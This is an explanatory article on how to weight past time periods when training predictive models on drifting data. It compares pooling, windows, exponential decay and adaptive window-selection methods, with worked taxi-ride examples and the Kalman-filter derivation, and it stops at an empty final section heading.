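# Weighting past time periods when training on drifting data: pooling, exponential decay and recent-only training

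## What does it mean to weight past periods, and what are the usual choices?

A predictive model is trained on past records to predict later cases. If the process behind the records changes, older records become a less reliable guide, and whoever trains the model must decide how much weight to give them. A common approach is to divide the past into periods (weeks, months or years), treat the data within each period as draws from one distribution, and give each period a weight. Forecasters have long weighted data by age. Luxenberg and Boyd (2024), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Models*, credit Brown with introducing the exponentially weighted average to statistics in 1956, as a way to forecast demand, and find forerunners in Poisson's work in the 19th century.

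Suppose a company wants to predict how long New York taxi rides will take next month. The city publishes trip records for its yellow cabs, in most months more than a million. Each past ride has inputs, such as the weekday, the hour, the pick-up and drop-off locations and the distance, and one output, the duration. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Jeong, Johari and colleagues, 2025) uses these five inputs to predict durations in late December 2022 from rides in the Decembers of 2019, 2020 and 2021. The periods don't have to be consecutive months. Using only Decembers keeps holiday traffic in the training data, so the remaining difference between periods is the change from year to year.

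### Training, drift and the target

Training uses a loss, a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. With squared error, a prediction of 14 minutes for a ride that took 18 has a loss of 16. The trainer picks a class of models, say all linear formulas in the five inputs, and searches it for the model with the smallest average loss on the past rides. This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It works because the average loss over many past rides is close to the expected loss on new rides, provided that the new rides come from the same distribution as the old ones.

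Drift is a change over time in that distribution. Chance variation does not count: as Žliobaitė (2010), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, points out, noisy data can come from a source that has not moved at all. Nor does she count seasonality whose timing is known in advance. If T is the latest period with data, the quantity the company cares about is the expected loss in the next one,

R_{T+1}(f) = E_{T+1}[ loss(Y, f(X)) ],

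where f is the model, X the inputs of a ride, Y its duration, and the expectation runs over rides in period T+1. Nobody can compute this number at training time, since no ride from the target period has taken place. Some assumption has to fill the gap. According to Žliobaitė, most methods assume that the next data will come from the same source as the latest data, although their designers rarely say so.

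We need to distinguish input changes, which alter the distribution of inputs, P(X), from relationship changes, which alter the output that goes with a given input, P(Y | X).

New York has had both kinds of change. *Changing Demand for New York Yellow Cabs during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Manley, Ross and Zhuang, 2021) compares thirteen spring weeks of 2020 with the matching weeks of 2019. The share of pick-ups in dense commercial zones fell from 25.7% to 17.6%, the share in the denser residential zones rose from 15.1% to 19.2%, and travel moved out of the late evening into working hours. These are changes in the inputs, and they don't show whether a given ride took as long as before. The toll introduced in January 2025 for driving into part of the city changed the relationship between a ride's inputs and its duration. *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues,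 2025) estimates that the toll raised speeds inside the zone by 11%. At that rate, a ride within the zone that used to take 20 minutes now takes about 18 over the same streets at the same hour, so records from 2024 overstate its duration.

*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) calls a change in the inputs alone covariate shift and a change in the relationship between inputs and outputs concept drift. Other papers call these "virtual" and "real" drift. *Drift Happens* adds a third kind, label shift, which is a change in the mix of outputs, and notes that the kinds rarely occur alone. A change in the inputs can show up in unlabelled data, but detecting a change in the relationship typically requires labelled data (*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, 2026).

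The distinction between input changes and relationship changes matters somewhat when choosing weights, although Žliobaitė doubts that it matters much in practice, because by Bayes' rule the relationship depends on how the inputs are distributed within each class of output. A flexible model trained on plenty of residential rides will predict such rides well whether they make up 15% or 19% of the traffic, so an input change alone need not make old data less useful. It does more harm to a crude model, whose best compromise between types of ride depends on the mix. A relationship change makes old data less useful for both kinds of model. A period weight cannot treat the two changes separately, because it scales all the data in the period by the same factor.

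### The weighted loss and the standard schemes

Number the periods backwards, so that k = 1 is the latest, k = 2 the one before it, and k = K the oldest in use. Let n_k be the number of examples in period k and L_k(f) the average loss of model f on them. Weighted training, or weighted ERM, chooses the model that minimises

β_1·L_1(f) + β_2·L_2(f) + … + β_K·L_K(f) = Σ_k β_k·L_k(f),

where the period weights β_k are non-negative and sum to one. Each β_k is the share of the training loss that belongs to period k, and a single example in that period carries β_k / n_k. The method places no demand on the type of model, as long as its training procedure accepts a weight for each example.

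Four schemes cover most practice.

**Pooling** counts every past example equally, so β_k = n_k / N, where N is the total number of examples. Holzinger and Colletti train their models this way on everything up to a cut-off date, and describe regular retraining on the full history as realistic for deployed systems.

**A window** keeps the latest W periods, weights their examples equally and drops the rest, so β_k = n_k / (n_1 + … + n_W) for k up to W and β_k = 0 for older periods. A short window leaves little data to fit, while a long one makes the model slow to adapt to change, so the best length depends on how fast the data drift and how noisy they are.

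**Exponential decay** shrinks the weight by a constant factor θ, between 0 and 1, with every period of age:

β_k = θ^(k−1) / (1 + θ + … + θ^(K−1)).

People usually state the decay as a half-life H, the age at which a period's weight has fallen to half. This means θ^H = 1/2, so H = −log 2 / log θ, or equivalently θ = 2^(−1/H). As θ approaches 1, the weights become equal, and as it approaches 0, the latest period gets all the weight. Whether exponential decay is the right weighting depends on how the data drift.

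**Recent-only training** sets β_1 = 1 and all other weights to zero. It is a window of length one.

Donker van Heel and Shephard (2026), in *Filtering without recursion and some of its uses in financial economics*, list hyperbolic weights alongside uniform and exponential ones. A hyperbolic weight is proportional to 1/(j + a) for data of age j. With a = 2, it halves after two periods but takes another four to halve again, whereas an exponential weight that halves after two periods halves again after another two. Hyperbolic weights therefore give the distant past more influence. Donker van Heel and Shephard also describe mixtures of simpler schemes, such as exponential decays with half-lives of 2, 4, 8 and 16 periods.

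All of these schemes give an older example at most the weight of a newer one, but the weighted loss does not require this. When Jeong and colleagues fitted the weights of their three Decembers to data, 2020 mostly received zero and 2019 received slightly more than 2021. Exponential decay cannot produce this pattern with any half-life. They suggest the pandemic was the reason, because 2020 looked unlike 2022 and the pandemic's effects had not fully gone by late 2021.

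### Equal periods or equal examples

Weighting everything equally can mean giving each period the same weight, β_k = 1/K, or giving each example the same weight, β_k = n_k / N. Jeong and colleagues call both pooling, but the formulas agree only if all periods hold the same number of examples.

Pooling and equal weighting per period can give a period very different shares of the training loss. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *COVID-19 Impact on the NYC For-Hire Industry* reports 217,000 yellow-cab trips a day in February 2020 and 8,000 a day in April, or about 6.3 million and 240,000 trips over the two months. A model that pools the two months gets under 4% of its loss from April. Equal shares per period would raise April to 50%, and each April ride would then count for as much as 26 February rides. The larger share may well be sensible for predicting May 2020, because May traffic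 resembled April's far more than February's, but half of the loss would then depend on about 4% of the data.

Exponential decay has the same ambiguity. With a half-life of two months and March left out, April gets two thirds of the weight if the decay applies to the periods' shares. If it applies to each ride, so that a February ride counts half as much as an April ride, a period's share is proportional to n_k·θ^(k−1), and April gets 7%. People using software that takes a weight for each example tend to end up with the per-ride version, often without noticing that they have made a choice.

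### How much data the weights leave

Uneven weights have a cost in noise, and effective sample size measures it. Nagler, Brock and Palm (2026), in *Online Bootstrap Inference for the Trend of Nonstationary Time Series*, derive it from averages. If n independent observations have the same variance σ², their plain mean has variance σ²/n. A weighted mean with weights w_i that sum to one has variance σ²·Σw_i². Setting the two equal gives

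effective sample size = 1 / Σ_i w_i²,

the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same noise. The formula usually carries the name of Kish, whose 1965 work *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021) cites for it. It runs from 1, when a single item holds all the weight, to the full count, when all weights are equal.

With four periods of equal size and a half-life of two periods, θ = 2^(−1/2) ≈ 0.707. Before normalisation, the weights are 1, 0.707, 0.5 and 0.354, which sum to 2.561. Dividing each weight by that sum gives 0.39, 0.28, 0.20 and 0.14, which add up to 1.01 because of rounding. The squares of the normalised weights sum to 0.286, and 1/0.286 is about 3.5.

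| Scheme | Weights, latest period first | Effective number of periods |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 |
| Exponential decay, half-life 2 | 0.39, 0.28, 0.20, 0.14 | 3.5 |
| Window of 2 | 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Recent-only training | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |

With a million rides in each month, decay at this rate leaves the equivalent of 3.5 million rides out of four million. This loss is modest, given that the latest month gets almost three times the weight of the oldest. A longer history would add little, because the effective sample size under exponential decay approaches a ceiling of (1 + θ)/(1 − θ), here about 5.8 periods. When periods differ in size, the effective sample size, measured in examples, is 1 / Σ_k (β_k² / n_k). For February and April 2020 with equal shares, this is about 0.9 million rides, against 6.5 million under pooling.

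The same arithmetic shows how quickly a decay factor close to 1 can discount old data. *Creating case weights based on time*, a tutorial from tidymodels, a collection of modelling packages for the programming language R, forecasts ridership at a Chicago train station from 5,457 days of records. It gives each day the weight base^days and considers bases of 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999. The half-lives are about 69 days, just under two years, and 19 years; the effective sample sizes are roughly 200, 2,000 and 5,300 days. The tutorial rejects 0.99, which leaves data more than a year old with almost no influence, and chooses a value near 0.999 by looking at the curves, without comparing forecast errors.

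Effective sample size is a rule of thumb. Martino and Elvira (2026), in *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures*, stress that it depends only on the weights and not on where the data lie, so equal weights get the maximum score even if every sample comes from the wrong region. With drifting data, pooling therefore always gets the best score, however outdated the old periods are. The formula's derivation may also not hold under drift, because variances may differ between periods and observations may depend on one another. Nagler and colleagues find that the formula still gives the right scale under standard assumptions about that dependence.

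Pooling can fail because it gives old examples the same weight as recent ones, however much conditions have changed, and adding more of this old data does not make the model fit the target period better. Recent-only training can fail because a single period may contain too few examples, so the model learns chance patterns in that period as well as those that will carry over to the next.

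## How much old data should be kept, and can the data decide?

A training window can be any length from the most recent period alone to the full pooled history. The best length balances sampling error, which comes from having finite data, against drift error, which comes from older data differing from the target. Anyone who knows how fast the data drift can calculate this length, but few people know the rate, so several recent methods choose the window from the data alone.

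### The best window under steady drift

Theorists usually treat each example as its own period. One example arrives at each step, independently of the others, and the distribution changes by at most Δ between steps. If Δ = 0.001, for instance, the probability of any event can change by at most 0.1 percentage points per step. The trainer has to choose h, the number of most recent examples to use, all with equal weight.

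The sampling error depends on how rich the class of models is, because a rich class usually contains a model that fits a small sample well by luck. For classifiers, the standard measure of richness is the VC dimension ν, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label yes or no in every possible way. A linear classifier with nine inputs has ν = 10. With h examples, the average loss of every model in the class simultaneously differs from its expected loss by at most order √(ν/h).

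The drift error needs only addition. An example that is j steps old comes from a distribution at most jΔ away from the current one, so over a window of h examples the average loss can be off by at most hΔ. (The target lies one step further on, which adds at most another Δ.) The total is

error(h) ≈ √(ν/h) + hΔ.

The first term falls as h grows and the second rises. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so √ν / (2h^(3/2)) = Δ, which gives

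h = (ν/(4Δ²))^(1/3), with an error of about 1.9·(νΔ)^(1/3).

Both terms are correct only up to constant factors, so papers drop the constants and give a window of order (ν/Δ²)^(1/3) and an error of order (νΔ)^(1/3). If the constant in each term is 1, then with ν = 10 and Δ = 0.001 the best window has about 136 examples and the bound is about 0.41.

| Window h | Sampling error | Drift error | Sum |
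|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| 68 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| 136 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| 272 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 544 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

How the bound changes with h is more informative than its value of 0.41, which is no use as a forecast of accuracy and rests on arbitrary constants of one. A window half or twice the best length raises the bound by only 11% to 14%, so a rough estimate of Δ is enough. A window four times too long raises it by 67%, compared with 42% for one four times too short. Because of the cube root, the error falls slowly as drift slows. If the data drift eight times more slowly, the best window becomes four times as long but the error only halves. Drift also keeps the error from going to zero as data accumulate, because data beyond the best window don't help.

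The formula uses drift per example, so the best window also depends on the volume of data. Suppose the taxi company wants to classify rides as longer or shorter than 20 minutes, there are a million rides a month, and the distribution moves steadily by 0.01 a month. The drift per ride is then 0.00000001, and for ν = 10 the best window holds about 290,000 rides, or nine days' worth. For a much richer class, with ν = 10,000, it holds about three months' worth. The best window covers less time when more data arrive each month or the model is simpler.

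The cube-root rate took most of the 1990s to establish. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, trace it to work by Helmbold and Long in 1991 on learning rules that drift. Bartlett introduced the assumption of a known limit on the change per step in 1992. Barve and Long showed in 1996 that under this assumption no method can beat (νΔ)^(1/3) by more than a constant factor, and by 1998 Long had a method that attains this rate, even if no model in the class is correct. These results were for binary classification. Hanneke and Yang (2015), in *Statistical Learning under Nonstationary Mixing Processes*, extended the result to other bounded losses.

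### Discrepancy, a finer measure of drift

The early papers measured Δ by total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event. This can overstate the harm, because it counts changes that don't affect the loss of any model in the class. Suppose every model in the class uses only the distance of a ride, and many pick-ups move to another neighbourhood where rides have the same mix of distances and take just as long for a given distance. The distribution of the records changes a lot, but every model's expected loss stays the same.

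Discrepancy leaves such changes out. For two distributions P and Q it is the largest difference in expected loss over all models f in the class:

disc(P, Q) = max_f | E_P[loss(f)] − E_Q[loss(f)] |.

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh introduced discrepancy in 2009 for training on one source of data and predicting on another, and Mohri and Muñoz Medina applied it to drift in 2012. If losses lie between 0 and 1, discrepancy never exceeds total variation distance. Hanneke and Yang prove their bounds for discrepancy and note that the same proofs work for total variation. Δ can therefore stand for the discrepancy between one step and the next. When every period has many examples, we can estimate the discrepancies from the data, but with a single example per step there is nothing to average.

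### When the change is a single break

Some changes happen all at once, such as the start of the New York toll. Even then, it can be better to keep some of the data from before the change, as Pesaran and Timmermann (2007) showed for regression forecasts in *Selection of estimation window in the presence of breaks*. The old data bias the forecast but also reduce its variance, and the reduction in variance can outweigh the bias.

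A single average is enough to see why. Take a route on which rides lasted 20 minutes on average before the toll and last 18 minutes now, with a standard deviation σ of 8 minutes. The company has m = 20 rides from after the break and adds q rides from before it. With a break of size δ = 2 minutes, the expected squared error of the combined average is

σ²/(m + q) + (q·δ/(m + q))²,

where the first term is variance and the second is squared bias. The 20 new rides alone give 3.2. With 13 old rides the variance falls to 1.94 and the squared bias is 0.62, for a total of 2.56, or 20% less. Thirteen is the best number in this case. Any number below 80 is better than none, but with 1,000 old rides the error rises to 3.9.

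The benefit disappears as new data come in. Once the company has 2,000 rides from after the toll, the best number of old rides to add is 8, and they change almost nothing. But pooling the entire history helps if the break is smaller than σ/√m, the standard error of the average of the new rides. A break that small is hard to tell from chance with the new data alone. Missing one therefore need not do much harm, and a rule that discards old data at the slightest sign of change will often discard too much.

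The calculation needs the date and size of the break, just as the earlier one needed Δ. Pesaran and Timmermann note that the date and size are unknown in practice.

### Doubling the window

Hanneke and Yang showed that if the total drift over t steps grows no faster than t^α, with α below 1, then knowing α is enough to drive the average excess risk towards zero. When nearby examples depend on one another, their method trains on examples spaced some steps apart, which works provided that the dependence fades with distance in time. But the guarantee is asymptotic, so we can infer little from it about the risk for any given amount of data. Their bound for finite samples relied on a window chosen with full knowledge of the drift at each step. They left open whether a rule that does not use the drift rates could achieve the same bound, and considered an answer important for making the theory usable.

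Mazzetto and Upfal found such a rule:

1. Start with h = 1.
2. For every model in the class, take the average loss on the latest h examples and on the latest 2h examples. Find the largest difference between the two averages.
3. If this difference is at most 4·S(h), double h and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop and train on the latest h examples.

The rule also stops when there is not enough data to double again. S(h) is an upper bound on the sampling error. For classifiers, it shrinks like √(ν/h), with extra terms that depend on the accepted probability of failure.

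The rule checks whether doubling the window from h to 2h examples would improve the bound on the error. It doesn't estimate how far the latest distribution is from the earlier ones, which a single example could not reveal. Doubling cuts the bound on the sampling error by about 29%. By the triangle inequality, the drift error grows by no more than the discrepancy between the average distribution over the latest h steps and that over the latest 2h. Both averages cover at least h examples, so the rule can estimate this discrepancy fairly well from the data. If the discrepancy is small, doubling does not make the bound worse. If it is large, at least one of the latest 2h distributions must differ from the current one by more than S(h), and a longer window cannot have a much better bound.

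A class may contain infinitely many models, so step 2 can't always check them one by one. For many binary classifiers, the difference can instead be found by flipping the labels of the newer half of the latest 2h examples and training a classifier on all 2h. If its error rate is e, the difference is ½ − e. Without drift, the flipped and unflipped halves contradict each other and e stays near one half. If the relationship between inputs and labels has reversed between the two halves, a single classifier can fit both and e is small. This method requires e to be the lowest error rate that the class can reach, which is hard to compute for many classes. Mazzetto and Upfal allow for approximations, but the guarantee is then weaker.

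Their Theorem 1 gives the guarantee. Let error(ĥ) be the largest difference, over all models, between the average loss on the selected window ĥ and the expected loss under the latest distribution P_T. With probability at least 1 − δ (here δ is the accepted probability of failure),

error(ĥ) ≤ C · min over h ≤ T of [ C₁/√h + max_{t<h} disc(P_T, P_{T−t}) + C₂·√(log(log(h+1)/δ)/h) ],

where C is a fixed constant, and C₁ and C₂ depend on the class. For classifiers C₁ is of order √ν, and the excess risk of the trained model obeys a bound of the same form.

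The first two terms in the brackets are the sampling error and drift error, and the minimum runs over all windows. Up to a constant factor, the rule therefore does as well as somebody who knew every discrepancy and used them to pick the window with the best bound. The third term is added because the rule does not know the discrepancies. It contains only the logarithm of a logarithm of h, which is about 2.6 for a million examples. The theorem answers the question Hanneke and Yang left open, with a slightly better bound than they asked for. Their bound adds up the drift over all steps in the window, whereas the theorem uses the largest distance from the current distribution. If the distribution moves back and forth by 0.001 at each step, the sum keeps growing and a method built on it ends with an error of order 0.1. The largest distance stays at 0.001, and with enough data the error falls to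 that order too. Mazzetto and Upfal also prove that, for classifiers, no method can improve on the first two terms by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

The constants are a serious weakness, though. With losses of 0 or 1, the difference in step 2 cannot exceed one half, because the longer window contains the shorter one. If ν = 10 and S(h) is simply √(10/h), then 4·S(h) stays above one half until h passes 640. Given enough data, the rule would therefore go on to at least 1,024 examples however fast the data drift, although 136 would be best in the example above. The theorem still holds, but with the constants from its proof the bound is greater than 1, so it doesn't limit the error rate. The rule shows that adapting to unknown drift is possible in principle, but using it on a modest amount of data would require lowering the threshold and losing the guarantee.

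S(h) is also a worst-case value and can be much too high for a particular dataset. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) addresses this for a simpler problem, estimating how probability is spread over categories, such as the items bought from an online retailer. For k categories, S(h) is of order √(k/h). If the shop has 1,000 items but ten of them make up nearly all sales, the real sampling error is closer to √(10/h), ten times smaller, and under steady drift the best window is shorter by a factor of 4.6. The new method estimates the sampling error from the observed frequencies, without needing k. It also allows for items that appear or disappear over time, which the 2023 method could not handle, and compares each new window with all the shorter ones it has kept, not only the last.

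### Keeping the largest window that is not clearly worse

Huang and Wang (2025), in *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity*, compare trained models instead of whole classes of models. Their data come in periods of B examples each. For every window length W, they train a model on the latest W periods. Then, for every shorter length i, they compare this model's loss on the latest i periods with the loss of a model trained on only those periods. The W-model normally has the higher loss, because the other model was fitted to the data being used for the comparison. If the gap is below a threshold for every i, window W is admissible, and the method uses the longest admissible window. Huang and Wang call this "expansion until proven guilty".

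The thresholds reflect how large the gap could be by chance. For squared error and similar losses with a single well-defined minimum, the threshold for window i is proportional to d·log(n)/(B·i), where d is the number of parameters and n is the current period. For less regular losses, it is proportional to the square root of that quantity. The threshold therefore gets stricter as the window gets longer. To save computation, the method can try only windows of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, plus the longest still available.

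Comparing trained models has an advantage when drift affects all models alike. Suppose road works make every ride less predictable and raise every model's squared error by the same amount. The discrepancy between old and new data is then large, so the doubling rule may stop, even though the best model hasn't changed and the old data are still just as useful for finding it. Huang and Wang's similarity measure is unaffected by this shared increase because it compares how far each model is from the best one in the same period.

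Their guarantee depends on the number of stable stretches of time. A stretch is stable if the best parameters move less during it than the sampling error of a model trained on the whole stretch. If J stable stretches cover the history of N periods, the total excess risk over all N periods is of order J·(d/B + 1) for squared error and similar losses, apart from logarithmic factors. A matching lower bound shows that no method can do fundamentally better. Two histories with the same total movement can have very different numbers of stable stretches. For example, suppose a single parameter moves by 0.001 in each of a million periods, with one example per period. If it alternates between up and down, the whole history is one stable stretch. If it keeps going in one direction for 100 periods before it turns, there are about 10,000 stretches.

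The trade-off is also more favourable for these well-behaved losses, because sampling adds d/h to the excess risk and drift adds the square of the distance that the best parameters have moved. Balancing d/h against (hΔ)² again gives a window of order (d/Δ²)^(1/3), but the excess risk is of order (dΔ)^(2/3), the square of the earlier rate. When dΔ = 0.01, the new rate is about 0.05 and the earlier one about 0.22. Huang and Wang prove an average excess risk for their method that agrees with the new rate.

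Huang and Wang tested their adaptive method on two sets of real data. The first contains daily electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria from January 2016 to October 2020. A linear regression predicts each day's demand from that day's minimum and maximum temperature, rainfall and sunshine. They compared their method with fixed windows of 1, 7, 14, 30, 180, 365 and 1,826 days. The 30-day window was the best of these, and the adaptive method did about as well.

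In the second test, the task is to choose how many nurses to schedule each week. The test uses weekly emergency visits for vomiting in New York City from January 2019 to the end of 2023, and assumes that one nurse can handle three visits. Each nurse too few costs 0.7 and each nurse too many costs 0.3, so the ideal choice is the 70th percentile of next week's demand. The fixed windows ranged from 1 to 208 weeks. Relying on data from more than six months back cost twice as much as using only the previous week, probably because the period includes the pandemic. The adaptive method cost 3% to 64% less than the fixed windows. The 3% figure comes from the best fixed window, which is a demanding comparison because nobody could have known in advance which window would be best.

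However, the user still has to set a constant in the method's thresholds. Huang and Wang set it to 10 for electricity, 5 for nurses, and 0.3 and 0.5 in two simulations. A larger constant makes the method slower to drop old data. They leave thresholds that adjust themselves to the noise for future work. Until those exist, a user has to try several values of the constant on past data, much as one would try several window lengths.

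The faster version of the method also deletes everything older than the window it has just chosen. That saves memory, but the older data are gone if old conditions return. Even without deletion, a window is an unbroken stretch that ends in the present, so it cannot keep December 2019 while leaving out December 2020, as the weights that Jeong and colleagues fitted to the taxi data did.

### Choosing between models, and adapting neural networks

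A company faces the same problem when it wants to know which of its trained models is best now. The latest period may have too few examples for a reliable comparison, and older ones may favour a model that has since become outdated. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, give a method for choosing the window. For each window, they compute the model's average loss and use the variance of the losses to estimate how much of that average could be noise. They then compare the average with that of every shorter window, and count as bias any difference beyond what noise in the two windows could explain. The method picks the window where the noise plus the largest such bias is smallest, and its error is close to that of the best window, up to logarithmic factors.

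Han and colleagues compare two models by applying this procedure to the difference between the models' losses. This helps when conditions change for both models at once. For example, a month of bad weather raises both losses but may not change the difference, in which case data from that month remain useful. For more than two models, they use a knockout tournament.

They ran the tournament on two datasets. With the first, they estimated the weekly share of new machine-learning preprints that dealt with deep learning, from March 2020 to December 2023. The five candidates were averages over training windows of different lengths, and only five preprints a week were available for choosing between them. With the second, they predicted apartment prices in Dubai from 211,432 sales over 192 months. The ten candidates were two kinds of tree-based model, each trained on five different windows. The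 table compares the adaptive method with selection based on the latest 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 periods.

| Data and measure of error | Adaptive | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprints, excess error × 1,000 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Dubai, squared error of log price | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.091 | 0.095 |

The adaptive method was not the best on either dataset. On the preprints, its excess error was about 40% higher than that of the 64-week window. But the 64-month window was among the worst on the Dubai data, where prices changed more abruptly. A fixed window of 16 periods matched the adaptive method on both datasets. The tests are therefore better evidence that the method avoids bad windows than that it finds the best one. Han and colleagues also set the range of the loss to zero in all their tests. This removes a safety margin from the noise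 estimate, so their theorem does not strictly apply to the version they tested.

For a neural network, training a new model for every candidate window usually takes too much computation. In *Adapting to Online Distribution Shifts in Deep Learning*, Baby, Han and colleagues (2025) keep a small pool of copies of the same network, each trained only on data that arrive after its own start date. The start dates follow overlapping grids of long, medium and short intervals, hence the name multi-resolution instances. Over T rounds, the pool has at most about log T active copies at any time. If the data have been stable since some date, at least one active copy has trained on at least a quarter of the data since then and on nothing earlier.

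The method sets aside part of each round's data for validation, to find out which copies are currently good. It measures each copy's accuracy on the latest round, then the latest two, four and so on, and stops when doubling the number of rounds changes the accuracy too much. This applies Mazzetto and Upfal's rule to one model at a time, and Baby and colleagues call it cross-validation through time. It avoids the computationally demanding search over an entire class of models, because it compares only a few networks that already exist. The final prediction comes from a mixture of the copies, weighted by their accuracy, or from the best single copy if that appears more accurate.

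Baby and colleagues tried this with five ways of updating a network on satellite images, news headlines and research papers from Wild-Time, a benchmark of naturally drifting data sets. Average accuracy rose in all 15 combinations of data set and updating method, by between 0.13 and 3.24 percentage points. Daniely and colleagues' 2015 scheme, which uses a pool of models, lowered accuracy in 12 of the 15. The gains on the research papers were mostly below 0.6 points, which may be too small to justify training several networks. Accuracy also dropped at some dates, though it usually recovered soon afterwards. Baby and colleagues attribute the drops to abrupt changes, because the validation data then come from before the change and the wrong copies score better on them.

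A mixture of models with different start dates gives recent data more weight than older data, because every model has used the latest data but only the oldest model has used the earliest. For example, averaging the means over the latest one, two, three and four periods gives the periods weights of 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06, latest first. These are close to the weights of 0.53, 0.27, 0.13 and 0.07 from exponential decay with a half-life of one period.

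## When is exponential decay the right choice, and how fast should it be?

Exponential decay has only one parameter, the factor θ, and is easy to update. For a simple average, the company multiplies the old value by θ and adds 1 − θ times the newest observation, so it does not need to store any history. With a window of W periods, it has to store the last W observations so that it can subtract each one when it drops out. In a twelve-month window, April 2020 has a twelfth of the weight until the data for April 2021 come in and then has none, so the average can jump even if traffic did not change that month.

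Exponential decay is convenient, and if the quantity of interest follows a random walk, no other weighting of a long history has a smaller expected error.

### The best weights for a random walk

According to QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth*, a lecture in an online economics course, Milton Friedman used exponentially decaying weights in 1956 to model how consumers forecast their income. He argued only informally that the weights were plausible. In 1960 John Muth worked backwards from the weights to a process for which they are optimal, a random walk observed with noise.

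Take the average duration of rides on one route. Each month, the true average equals last month's plus a random step with mean zero. The company sees only the average of the rides that took place, which differs from the true one by chance. Let q be the variance of the steps divided by the variance of this noise, and measure all squared errors in units of the noise variance. Each month the company combines its old estimate with the new observation:

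new estimate = (1 − α)·old estimate + α·new observation.

Repeating this gives the k-th latest observation a weight of α(1 − α)^(k−1), which is exponential decay with θ = 1 − α. To find the best α, let V be the expected squared error of the old estimate. The new observation has an error of 1. The best combination weights the two in inverse proportion to their errors, so α = V/(V + 1), and the combined estimate has an error of V/(V + 1) as well, which is α. Before the next observation the true average takes another step, which adds q. Once the error has settled at a constant level, V = α + q. But α = V/(V + 1) also means that V = α/(1 − α). Setting the two expressions for V equal gives

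α²/(1 − α) = q, or α = (√(q² + 4q) − q)/2.

This is the steady state of the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity through noisy observations. With q = 0.1, α is about 0.27 and the half-life is 2.2 periods. With q = 0.01, α is about 0.095 and the half-life is 6.9 periods. The table compares four schemes by their expected squared error in forecasting next period's true average.

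| q | α | Half-life | Decay | Best window (length) | Recent-only | Pooling 100 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.3 | 10.9 | 11.0 (1) | 11.0 | 338 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.7 | 1.62 | 1.75 (2) | 2.00 | 34 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 2.2 | 0.37 | 0.42 (6) | 1.10 | 3.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 6.9 | 0.105 | 0.121 (17) | 1.01 | 0.35 |

When q is large, α approaches 1 and decay turns into recent-only training. When q is close to zero, the half-life becomes much longer than the history, so all periods get nearly the same weight, as in pooling.

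Decay beats the best window by at most about 15%. Choosing the right rate matters more than choosing between decay and a window. At q = 0.01, doubling or halving the best half-life raises the error by 24%, which makes decay worse than a window of the right length. For small q, the best half-life is about 0.69/√q, so a fourfold error in estimating q changes the half-life by only a factor of two.

The amount of data in each period affects q as much as the drift does. Suppose the true average ride time on the route moves by about 34 seconds a month, and single rides have a standard deviation of 8 minutes. With 20 rides a month, q is 0.1 and the best half-life is just over two months. With 2,000 rides a month, the noise variance is a hundred times smaller, q is 10, and the latest month should get 92% of the weight. Shocks that last only one month, such as bad weather, also count as noise, and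 collecting more rides does not reduce them. If they have the same variance as the lasting steps, q cannot exceed 1. A related argument leads to decay when whole distributions, rather than a single average, shift at random.

The forecast horizon does not affect the weights. The steps have mean zero, so the best forecast for next month is also the best forecast for any later month, though its error grows with the horizon.

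### Estimating the rate

To use the formula, the company needs an estimate of q. Pollock, in *The Integrated Moving-Average Model IMA(1, 1)*, rewrites the model in terms of the change from one observation to the next. Each change is the latest step plus the latest noise minus the previous noise, so an observation that is too high by chance produces a rise and then, usually, a fall. The correlation between successive changes is −1/(2 + q), which is −0.5 if there is only noise and close to zero if the steps are much larger than the noise. It is −0.476 for q = 0.1 and −0.498 for q = 0.01. With 50 periods, the standard error of this correlation is about 0.1, far too large to tell these two cases apart.

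Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, simulated random walks with noise, estimated the decay factor from the changes, and compared the resulting forecasts with those from equal weights. The table gives the mean squared forecast error relative to equal weights, so values above 1 mean that exponential decay made forecasts less accurate. Each value comes from 10,000 simulated histories.

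| Best half-life, in periods | 3.1 | 6.6 | 13.5 | 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 periods, drift known | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 50 periods, decay estimated | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| 200 periods, drift known | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 200 periods, decay estimated | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Having to estimate the decay rate barely reduces accuracy when there are 200 periods of data. With 50 periods and slow drift, the error in the estimated rate outweighs the benefit of decay, so equal weights are better. Even the best rate would help very little in these cases, because the level moves little in 50 periods.

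A short history also changes the best weights. Pesaran and colleagues derive the exact weights for a history of any length and note that exponential decay can approximate them poorly when the history is short and θ is close to 1. With four periods and q = 0.01, the exact weights are 0.259, 0.251, 0.246 and 0.244, latest first, while decay at the steady-state rate gives 0.289, 0.261, 0.236 and 0.214. Using the decay weights raises the expected error by less than 1%, so this matters much less than the choice of rate.

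### After a break and during a trend

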